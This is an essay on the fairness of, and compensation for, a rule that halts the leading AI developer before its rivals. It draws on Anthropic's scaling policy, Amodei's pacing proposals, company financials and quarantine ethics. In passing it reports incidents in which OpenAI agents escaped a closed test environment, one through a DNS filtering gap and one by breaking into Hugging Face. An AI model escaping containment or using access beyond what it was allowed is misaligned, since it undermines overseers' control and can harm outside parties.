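# Fairness and compensation when the leading AI developer is halted first

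## How one developer comes to be halted before the others

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have the money and chips to train them. Training begins with pretraining, in which many thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers in a neural network (its weights) until the network predicts a vast body of text and other data well. The company then trains the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. The company releases the finished model to customers, and its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments for the next one.

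Better models also have abilities that could do harm in the wrong hands, and developers look for these with dangerous-capability tests. A tester might ask a model to troubleshoot the steps for growing a pathogen, break into a practice network, or carry out a piece of AI research unaided, and then compare its results with those of human experts. A company or a government can set consequences for when a test finds a dangerous ability, the most drastic being that the developer must stop training.

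A halt is a required stop to training more capable models. It lasts until the developer meets a stated condition, such as proving that thieves cannot access its model weights. A trigger is a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, that sets off a halt when crossed.

Suppose three developers are in a race. Alder, the leader, crosses the trigger in January, with a lead time of four months over one rival, Birch, and nine months over another, Cedar. Suppose also that a halted developer needs six months to meet the condition for restarting. Under a leader-only halt, only Alder stops in January. Birch keeps training until it crosses the trigger in May, then has to stop. Alder restarts in July and Birch in November, so the gap between them is still four months, unless Birch can borrow Alder's safety work and restart sooner. Cedar is in a country without the rule, so it crosses in October and keeps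 training, three months behind Alder instead of nine. Under a general halt, which binds every frontier developer as soon as one has crossed, all three stop in January and restart in July with roughly the same gaps between them as before.

A rule can halt only the leader without naming it. The same text can apply to every developer (no training past this level without adequate safeguards), and Alder stops first only because it reached that level first. This is a reasonable way to write the rule, because a general halt in January would stop Birch's engineers over a danger that their own model does not yet pose.

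### By promise, by agreement or by order

Alder might stop because it had promised to, because it had made a deal with its rivals, or because a government ordered it to. The reason affects who can complain afterwards, because a company that promised to stop accepted the loss, at least when it made the promise, while one that was ordered to stop may never have accepted it.

A promise binds only the company that makes it, so Birch would not have to stop in May, as it does under the leader-only halt in the story. The company can also take the promise back. An agreement can bind everyone who signs it, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk antitrust suits. Presumably for this reason, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and in need of government support. Scher, Abecassis and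 colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement between states, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and curb dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications in use. This is close to a general halt, but it would begin with a treaty instead of waiting for a developer to cross a trigger.

A government order can take either form, but its reach is limited. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. An order that applies to every developer in the United States would still not bind developers in China.

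### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer facing the prospect of halting alone. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place if a model exceeded a certain capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

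That commitment did not depend on what rivals did, so on a plain reading Anthropic would have had to stop alone. But *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay posted on the day of the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The essay also grants that readers could easily think the policy was more binding than that.

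The rewrite, version 3.0, came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for it. One was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had reached a trigger. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Another reason was a lack of political support, as governments were focusing more on competitiveness than on safety. Finally, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which said that meeting its highest security standard for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable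 state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

This last reason applies most directly to halts, which end when the developer meets the condition. If no company can meet it alone, the one that stops first cannot end its halt by itself, and its rivals' lead times run out while it waits.

Anthropic begins its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) by arguing that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast, and the company has a commercial interest in its being right. Based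 on this argument, Anthropic split the policy into what it plans to do regardless of others and what it recommends for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally.

Part of the old promise remains in Appendix A. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Anthropic thus promises to use its lead for safety work but does not promise to fall behind. In the story, Alder would stop in January and start again when Birch got close, even if the safety work was unfinished.

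Appendix A commits Anthropic to delay in one other case, when every competitor with a highly capable model can already make a strong argument for its safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic would then be catching up on safety, so the delay would place no burden on it that its rivals had not already borne. Anthropic makes no firm commitment to delay outside these cases. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it explained in April 2026. In the current text it goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix leaves out. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, appears to still be current in early December.

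Whether the promise applies today depends on the definition of "highly capable". A model counts if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months, in April and July, which is a poor sign for a trigger that is supposed to be fixed in advance. The company conceded that the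 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November 2026 Anthropic said that it met the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). That seems to satisfy the first half of the Appendix A condition, although the second route to the threshold concerns the company's pace rather than any particular model. The other half, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, probably fails. Anthropic's chief executive, explaining a voluntary six-week training delay that month, described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When companies are that close, a promise to delay only while well ahead may never require a delay.

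### What Amodei wants the law to do

Amodei has asked for rules that would bind every frontier developer, and his requests grew within a year. In June 2026 he wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for a slower pace of improvement, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law built on five principles.

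Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the principles. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work within the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. The remaining two principles, a speed limit and a set of capability thresholds, are the ones that could halt the leading developer.

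Capability thresholds come closest to a trigger for halting one developer before the others. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's essay, under which government agencies could block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security had not improved to match. A developer would have to stop at a threshold only if its safeguards lagged, and the first to reach the threshold is by definition the leader. Unless the law also stopped companies below the threshold, it would in effect halt only the leader, though Amodei did not present it that way.

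According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he described two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power used for AI research and blocking models that lack matching safeguards. He preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. A limit on computing power would apply to every developer from the day it took effect. Blocking models without matching safeguards creates a better incentive for safety, but it can halt the leading developer alone.

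The speed limit would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The aim is to keep AI from building better AI faster than people can check the results. The wait is not a halt in the sense defined above, since the company may go on training with its older tools. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Whether a legal wait would affect companies evenly depends on how the law defines "significantly greater". Only the leader would wait if it means greater than the best model anywhere, but Birch and Cedar would also have to wait if it means greater than the company's own last model.

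In the November essay, however, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### Unfair, or merely useless

Alder's case raises two complaints. The first is that the halt wrongs the leader, because Alder loses months of work and income under a rule that lets its competitors carry on. The second is that the halt rewards the rivals, because Cedar closes most of a nine-month gap without doing anything to earn it. The complaints usually arise together, but either can arise alone. If a government paid Alder in full for its lost months, Alder would have little left to complain about, but Cedar would still be six months closer. If every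 government stopped all three companies and paid none of them, no rival would gain ground, but Alder would still lose money.

The leader may not simply be an injured party. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger and frequent critic of the AI companies, goes further and argues that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence induces others to race.

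Anthropic rewrote its policy on the argument that a lone pause might not make the world safer, and could make it less safe. That argument is about risk, unlike either of these complaints, and would stand even if nobody minded Anthropic's losses. People who argue about halts often conflate the risk argument with complaints about losses. Amodei comes close to doing so in the September essay, where he describes coordinated pacing as attractive because it allows time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

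Whether a halt is useful and whether it is fair are questions that need different evidence. Suppose one developer, Alder, is two years ahead of everyone else and stops for a year. The halt delays the danger by a year, which may be worth a great deal, but Alder alone bears the loss, so the halt is useful and perhaps unfair. Suppose instead that Alder is a month ahead of its rival Cedar, stops for a year, and is fully compensated. Alder then has no grievance, but the halt has delayed the danger by only a month.

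The safety objection also depends on whether rivals are halted when they cross the trigger. Anthropic had in mind competitors who never stop. If the law halts Alder in January and Birch in May, no company it covers trains past the trigger without safeguards, and the remaining safety concern is Cedar, which the law doesn't cover. Alder still has a grievance, because Birch could restart early using safety methods that Alder worked out during its halt, and Alder would then lose its four-month lead to a company that obeyed the same law.

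## What a halt costs the leader and what rivals gain

During its six months of waiting, Alder stands to lose the extra income from a better model, some or all of its lead, the money it has promised for computing power, and any staff who would rather be building. Anthropic made real figures for some of these public on October 26, 2026, when it filed its S-1, the document American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public.

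### The bill for stopping

A halt stops training but not sales of existing models, so Alder would lose only the income its next model would have added. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, this could still be a lot. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, 14 times the figure for a year earlier. About 80 percent came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If Birch brought out a better model, Alder's customers could move to it very quickly, and Alder would probably lose more from being overtaken than from the halt itself.

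Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how sensitive customers are to model quality. Revenue rose 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026) calls this poor growth in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He attributes it largely to the quality of the models, since people disliked several of Anthropic's, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. Anthropic had not been halted and had slipped only a little against the competition.

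A halt would also waste computing power, which the company commits to pay for years ahead. According to Kahn, Anthropic has promised cloud providers at least $475 billion, much of which it owes regardless of how much it uses, and chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. These estimates evidently count different things. All of them are several times the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand, but some contracts run for as long as 20 years, so a six-month halt would waste only a small part of the total.

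Half a year's spending is a better guide to the cost of a halt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If all the research computing had sat idle for those six months, Anthropic would have wasted a sum equal to about 60 percent of its revenue. The actual waste would be lower, because a halted developer would need some of the chips for the safety work that ends the halt. Anthropic could survive even the full loss. At the first half's rate, its cash would pay for more than six years of research computing, though that rate will certainly rise.

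Some of the contracts can be ended early. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, reported in June that either side could end Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A halted Anthropic could use that clause to stop paying, but SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, could use it to take the chips back. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic while competing with it. A leader halted alone might therefore spend months paying its rivals for chips it could not train on, while they continued training.

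A halt does less damage to the leader because its chips can do other work. The hardware that trains models can also run finished models for customers, which is called inference. The AI Futures Project's simplest plan for a pause relies on this. The government would require companies to devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. In a milder version, companies would devote at least 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, most of which they would have to publish.

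Customers wanted extra capacity in September 2026, when OpenAI was so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If OpenAI had been halted then, it could have moved training chips to serving customers and sold those subscriptions. But Anthropic's research budget is four times its serving budget, so a complete switch would give it about five times the capacity to serve customers, and it could hardly sell five times as much at the same price. The halted company's models would also be getting older while Birch's improved. Switching the chips would probably recover a good part of the loss in the first few months of a halt, and less in each month after that.

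The loss of staff is the hardest cost to quantify. An engineer who joined Alder to build the world's strongest model might move to Birch in February and take much of Alder's knowledge along. But evidence from Anthropic suggests that a halt might help to keep some staff. Amodei says that many of its recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. The departures that Nolan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* are of safety researchers, some of whom thought that Anthropic was pushing the industry too fast. A halt would do less to keep the engineers who train the models, and Birch would be keener to hire them.

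### How much of the lead is left

Lead time is the loss that people argue about most, and a short sum shows when it occurs. Count the months from the day Alder crosses the trigger. Alder's halt lasts H months, so it restarts at month H. Birch trails by L months, so it crosses at month L, stops for K months and restarts at month L + K. Alder's lead at restart is the difference between the two dates:

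lead at restart = L + K − H

In the story L is 4 and H is 6, with Alder restarting in July, so everything depends on K.

| Birch's halt (K) | When Birch passes the trigger | Alder's lead (4 + K − 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | November | 4 months, as before |
| 1 month | June | −1: Alder is a month behind |
| None, because Birch is outside the rule | May | −2: Alder is two months behind |

The two halts change Alder's lead by K − H, so the lead shrinks only if Birch's halt is shorter than Alder's or Birch never has to stop. If Birch needed eight months to meet the condition, perhaps because it had neglected security, Alder's lead would grow to six months. The size of the original lead matters only for whether the loss is enough to put Birch in front. In this example, Birch draws level if its halt lasts two months and overtakes Alder if it is shorter. On this arithmetic, a leader whose halt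 is shorter than its lead can't be overtaken, even by a rival that never stops.

A halt therefore doesn't let rivals win the race if the rule makes every developer wait equally long. Under a real rule it easily could, because K is likely to be smaller than H for several reasons.

The most legitimate reason is that developers can copy each other's safety work. Alder might need six months to invent a way of containing its model, and Birch one month to copy it. Amodei says that publishing safety techniques for other companies to adopt was part of the plan on which he founded Anthropic. OpenAI provided a small example in September, when it explained that an AI agent had escaped from a closed test environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. Other developers can now close the same gap without first having an escape. A K of one month is therefore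 good for safety, even though Alder bore most of the delay.

The government may also relax the rule early. The AI Futures Project itself suggests that the United States could relax its limit on risk if China sped up. If that happened in May, Alder would restart after four months instead of six. Birch would reach the trigger and continue without halting, so Alder would have lost its whole lead (4 + 0 − 4 = 0).

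Testers may also fail to notice that Birch has crossed, and Birch has reasons to hide it. Finally, the rival may be in a country without the rule, in which case K is zero however carefully the rule is drafted. For an American law, this mainly applies to rivals in China.

### Copying, theft and other complications

The formula treats Birch's speed as fixed. But rivals learn from the leader, some by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When the leader stops producing stronger models, a company that depends on copying them should slow down too.

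The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Amodei's estimate of the lead is similar. He puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

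If Chinese developers took twelve months to make what is normally four to eight months of progress, they would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of their usual speed. With H at 6 and K at 0, the formula puts the Americans two months behind if their lead was four months, and two months ahead if it was eight. At the slower Chinese speeds, a six-month halt would take away half the Americans' lead, leaving them two months ahead in the first case and four in the second.

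The year is a judgment that nobody has measured, and it assumes that every American developer stops. If only the leader halted, Birch would keep releasing better models until it crossed the trigger itself, and Cedar could copy those instead. Alder can't count on much of a slowdown unless it is far ahead of everyone or the others halt soon after it does.

The risk of theft reduces what the leader loses by halting. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so China might obtain a superhuman model right after they train one. If that happened, a lead in training would be worth very little, whatever the nominal value of L. A company that spent its halt improving security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most. Security was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for Anthropic's own delay.

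Alder would also make some progress during the halt. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data early and store it for the restart, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. A developer that ended a six-month halt with a large stock of good data would make up some of the time, which would reduce its loss but also undermine the halt.

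Even if Birch serves its full six months, it reaches Alder's level in May, two months before Alder can restart in July. Until then the companies have equally capable models, so Alder can't charge more for having the best one. The formula gives Alder its four-month lead back but doesn't account for those two months of sales.

The value of a month's lead also depends on how fast AI is progressing. If AI comes to do more of the research and progress above the trigger runs at twice the old speed, a four-month lead there equals eight months of progress at the old rate. Alder would benefit from this if Birch also stopped when its turn came. If Birch never stopped, its own two-month lead would equal four months of progress at the old rate.

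### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

Two leading developers slowed their own work in the second half of 2026 without a law requiring it. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Its safety policy has a threshold for such capabilities, so this was close to a trigger. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that on August 18 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI attributed its new urgency to the Astra finding and to a July incident in which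 its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

The second pause, which followed the DNS escape, ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models and stopped letting them use tools internally, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT and the service for software developers carried on as usual, so the company kept its income. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much the abandoned run had cost.

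The second pause also had a commercial cost. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. By October 23, when the company announced that training had resumed, it had barred internet access for frontier training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such a restriction may slow work long after a pause ends, and H doesn't include its effect.

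Neither pause obviously harmed OpenAI. Both began in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was the company struggling that quarter, against OpenAI and others. But a training pause in August affects models released months later, so one good quarter is weak evidence that the pauses did no harm.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. The formula supports his assessment if rivals keep going, since a six-week delay would then eliminate half of a three-month lead.

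OpenAI also paused, however, twice, for a total of about 25 days against Anthropic's 42. If each day of pausing set both companies back equally, Anthropic would have lost about two and a half weeks to OpenAI rather than six. The setbacks probably weren't equal, since OpenAI mostly stopped reinforcement learning while Anthropic delayed pretraining. Still, the two companies came fairly close to the case in which K equals H, even though each paused for its own reasons and without an agreement that the other would pause too.

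Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. The delay covers only the model's pretraining, not the company's other research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway, which is possible. But other steps in the same announcement look like substantial sacrifices. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

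The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted at the same time sets the company back much less, since its researchers still have the previous model and may use the new one for safety and security work. If the new model made research 10 percent faster, Anthropic would lose about a day and a half of progress by going two weeks without it. It would lose more if each model were a bigger improvement on the last, and the wait would then also matter more for safety.

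Investors didn't punish any of this. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they rose about 7 percent at the opening, according to Nolan, or about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, according to Reuters figures that Parekh relays. The rise doesn't show that halts do a company no harm. The essay also asked Congress for limits on every frontier company, which may have pleased shareholders more than the delay did, and there had been rumors all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. Investors may also see a voluntary six-week delay as a sign of confidence. They might react very differently to a six-month halt ordered by the government, especially if OpenAI weren't ordered to stop too.

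### What Anthropic told its investors about slowing alone

Anthropic's S-1, filed five weeks before it announced the delay, seems to conflict with that decision. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company told investors that it would let outside evaluators in on its own initiative, but that any slowing of the frontier would have to be industry-wide. He also reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in automating AI research. These are his paraphrases, and he is a critic. By Nolan's (2026) count in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages list threats to the business. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which encourages pessimism. A warning there that slowing alone would be ruinous is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast the company had staked money on.

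Employees, who have less to gain from it, have made the same point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the summer petition in which more than 1,200 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked for government help with pacing AI, arguing that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Within four months of the petition, two of those companies had slowed down alone, but only for weeks at a time, while Alder's halt lasts six months.

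Anthropic is also freer to stop than most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders who disliked a long voluntary halt could sell, which would lower the share price, but they could not outvote the founders.

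## Is a leader-only halt unjust? The argument premise by premise

A company can lose months of work without anyone having wronged it. If a fire shut Alder's data centers for half a year, Birch would gain on it just as quickly, and Alder could complain only to its insurer. To show that a leader-only halt is unjust, Alder has to show that other people owe it something. Its argument might run as follows:

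1. The leader bears a heavy cost, and its stopping protects everyone.
2. The leader's rivals are like it in the respects that matter, because they are building the same kind of system.
3. Those who are alike should share the costs of protecting the public.
4. Under a leader-only halt the rivals do not share the cost, and they profit from the leader's stop.
5. The halt therefore wrongs the leader unless someone compensates it.

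There is a close parallel in medical ethics. In *A general approach to compensation for losses*, Holm (2020) argues that society should compensate people it puts in quarantine or isolation, because everybody benefits while the losses fall on a few people who are not responsible for their condition and have no particular duty to bear the loss. Holm was considering individuals who lose wages or a job, and left open whether the reasoning applies outside infectious disease. Applying it to an AI company is an adaptation, and it fits poorly in places.

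### A halt is not a punishment

"Punishment" is the wrong word for a halt imposed on the leader. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1965 essay that punishment both hurts and expresses condemnation. He counted a parking ticket as a mere penalty because, although it hurts, it need not condemn anyone.

A leader-only halt need not condemn anyone either. The rule would stop Alder because of what its model can do, even if Alder had tested carefully, reported the result at once and broken no law. The halt is a precaution that ends when the danger is under control, whatever anyone thinks of Alder's conduct. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), makes a related distinction about pollution. Shue thinks it would be unfair to punish factory owners who could not have known what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere, for example by demanding double or triple damages,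 but perfectly fair to hold them responsible for the damage itself.

A government could still use a halt as a punishment in disguise. *The Expressive Theory*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, explains that he used his theory to expose attempts to punish people without the normal legal constraints. A regulator with a grudge might keep Alder idle for three months after Alder had met the condition for restarting, or write a condition that only Alder would find hard to meet. Alder would then have a serious grievance about being punished without a trial, but that grievance would have nothing to do with Birch.

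The complaint remains even if we call an honest halt a precaution. A doctor who isolates a patient with tuberculosis is not punishing him, but society may still owe the patient something for the months he loses.

### The infected patient is a danger too

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the leader created the danger. Shue starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. A child who does so has not done the household a favor. If Alder has built a model that could help someone grow a pathogen, making it safe is part of the cost of building it, just as a chemical plant pays for its own filters.

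But an infected person is also a source of danger, and the ethics of quarantine does not leave him to bear the whole burden. In 2002 the physician Ross Upshur proposed four principles for restricting liberty to protect public health, and *The Ethics of Quarantine* (Upshur 2003) applied them to the SARS epidemic. There must be a clear and measurable threat to others. The authorities must use the least restrictive measure that will work, and they must explain their reasons and allow appeals. The remaining principle, reciprocity, matters most to Alder. It requires a society that asks people to give up liberties for the good of others to help them do so. People in quarantine need food, shelter and understanding employers, and they should "suffer no penalty" for complying.

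Holm adds that a duty to stop does not cancel a claim to support. A fire officer burned during a rescue was doing her duty, but nobody would tell her to cover the costs herself. The example supports Alder's case less than it seems to, because the fire officer did not start the fire.

Alder also chose its risks in a way that most patients do not. Philosophers distinguish brute luck, which people get regardless of their choices, from option luck, which is the result of a deliberate gamble. Holm's example of brute luck is someone who catches flu on a crowded bus home. She chose the bus, but a stranger chose to go to work sick, the city's transport funding left the bus full, and she happened to pick the wrong one of the last two seats. Alder crossed the trigger because its engineers spent years and billions of dollars making the model more capable. They may not have wanted that particular ability,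 but Alder planned to reach the frontier first.

Choosing a risky activity doesn't always weaken a claim to compensation. Teachers catch flu more often than most people, and Holm points out that we don't think less of their claims for it, whereas a thrill-seeker who toured an Ebola hospital would get less sympathy. Amodei, who says he went into AI in the hope of curing diseases, would presumably compare his company to the teachers. Even if we accept that generous comparison, Alder's owners can hardly ask the public to cover their losses, since they would have kept the profits if the gamble had succeeded.

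NCCHPP's *The Principle of Reciprocity* (2014), a Canadian public health briefing, divides Upshur's reciprocity into the help that society gives people in carrying out their duties and the compensation it pays afterwards for their "sacrifice of income or time". The first part carries over to AI much better than the second. The briefing also cites Nigel Eastman, who argued in the 1990s that society has no right to take away mental patients' liberty to treat them without providing adequate resources for the treatment. The same reasoning applies to a halt that lasts until Alder meets RAND's highest security standard, because meeting it probably requires government help. A government that imposed this condition and withheld the help would leave Alder with no way out of the halt. Alder's claim to that help seems to me its soundest, and it doesn't require anyone to pay for lost profits.

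The case for compensation is weaker. Upshur's principle covers groups as well as individuals, and NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016) quotes him as saying that burdens on either "should be compensated". But governments have paid modestly. According to Holm, after SARS Canada paid full-time workers 400 Canadian dollars per week of quarantine, up to 6,000, and Ontario gave employees a right to unpaid leave and to their old jobs back. Holm considers such schemes inadequate. Even a generous scheme would protect a livelihood and a job to return to. The equivalent for a company might be enough money to stay solvent, well short of what Alder's next model might have earned.

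One of Holm's arguments for paying more fails altogether here. Compensating someone who has just lost her wages raises total welfare, because the money does more good for her than for the many taxpayers who each give up a little. But moving taxpayers' money to the shareholders of a frontier AI company would probably lower total welfare.

### Each in its turn

Premise 2 has support from a leading developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. If he is right, Alder and Birch differ mainly in timing.

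Public health officials might restrict Birch too. Upshur distinguishes isolation, which is for people with symptoms, from quarantine, which is for people who have been exposed to a disease and may yet fall ill. Alder resembles a patient with symptoms, while Birch, four months from the same result, is more like someone who has been exposed. Doctors quarantine exposed people because they can't tell who is about to become infectious. Capability tests can give some warning that Birch is getting close to Alder's result, so the principle of the least restrictive measure favors letting Birch continue until then.

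Alder's opponents can also use the similarity between the companies to argue that a rule stopping every developer at the same line treats them all alike, and that Alder has merely reached the line first. Similarly, the first driver to reach a red light has to wait but has no complaint against the drivers behind.

The comparison fails if the later cars wait for less time. Cedar never stops, and Birch could copy the safety method that Alder developed during its halt and restart after two months instead of six. Alder would then have lost its lead and paid for the method as well. It would be even worse off if it had shared its work before its own halt ended, for the sake of safety.

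*Reciprocity and Ethical Tuberculosis Treatment and Control* (Silva, Dawson and Upshur, 2016) quotes a definition of reciprocity that requires compensation for people "disproportionately burdened" by restrictive measures. Whether Alder's burden is disproportionate depends on how long Birch and Cedar stop, so nobody can tell on the day Alder crosses.

A company that pauses voluntarily can keep its burden from becoming too unequal. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which the company resumes training if other companies do not follow, and moves staff to alignment and product work in the meantime. A legal halt could not let the company resume on those terms without letting an unsafe model go ahead. A government that wants Alder to stay stopped whatever Cedar does has to address the unfairness in some other way.

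### No right to stay ahead

Few people would reject premise 3 outright, since taxpayers already share the cost of armies and fire brigades. The dispute is over which of Alder's losses should be shared. Idle chips look like a cost that qualifies, but a lost lead is more doubtful, because nobody has a right to stay ahead and competitors often take leads from each other without owing compensation.

Protecting the leader's place would also hurt the companies behind it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of the leader's motives and describes Amodei's September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf believes Amodei's concern is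 genuine, but the warning is fair, because a leading company will tend to conclude that justice requires keeping it in the lead.

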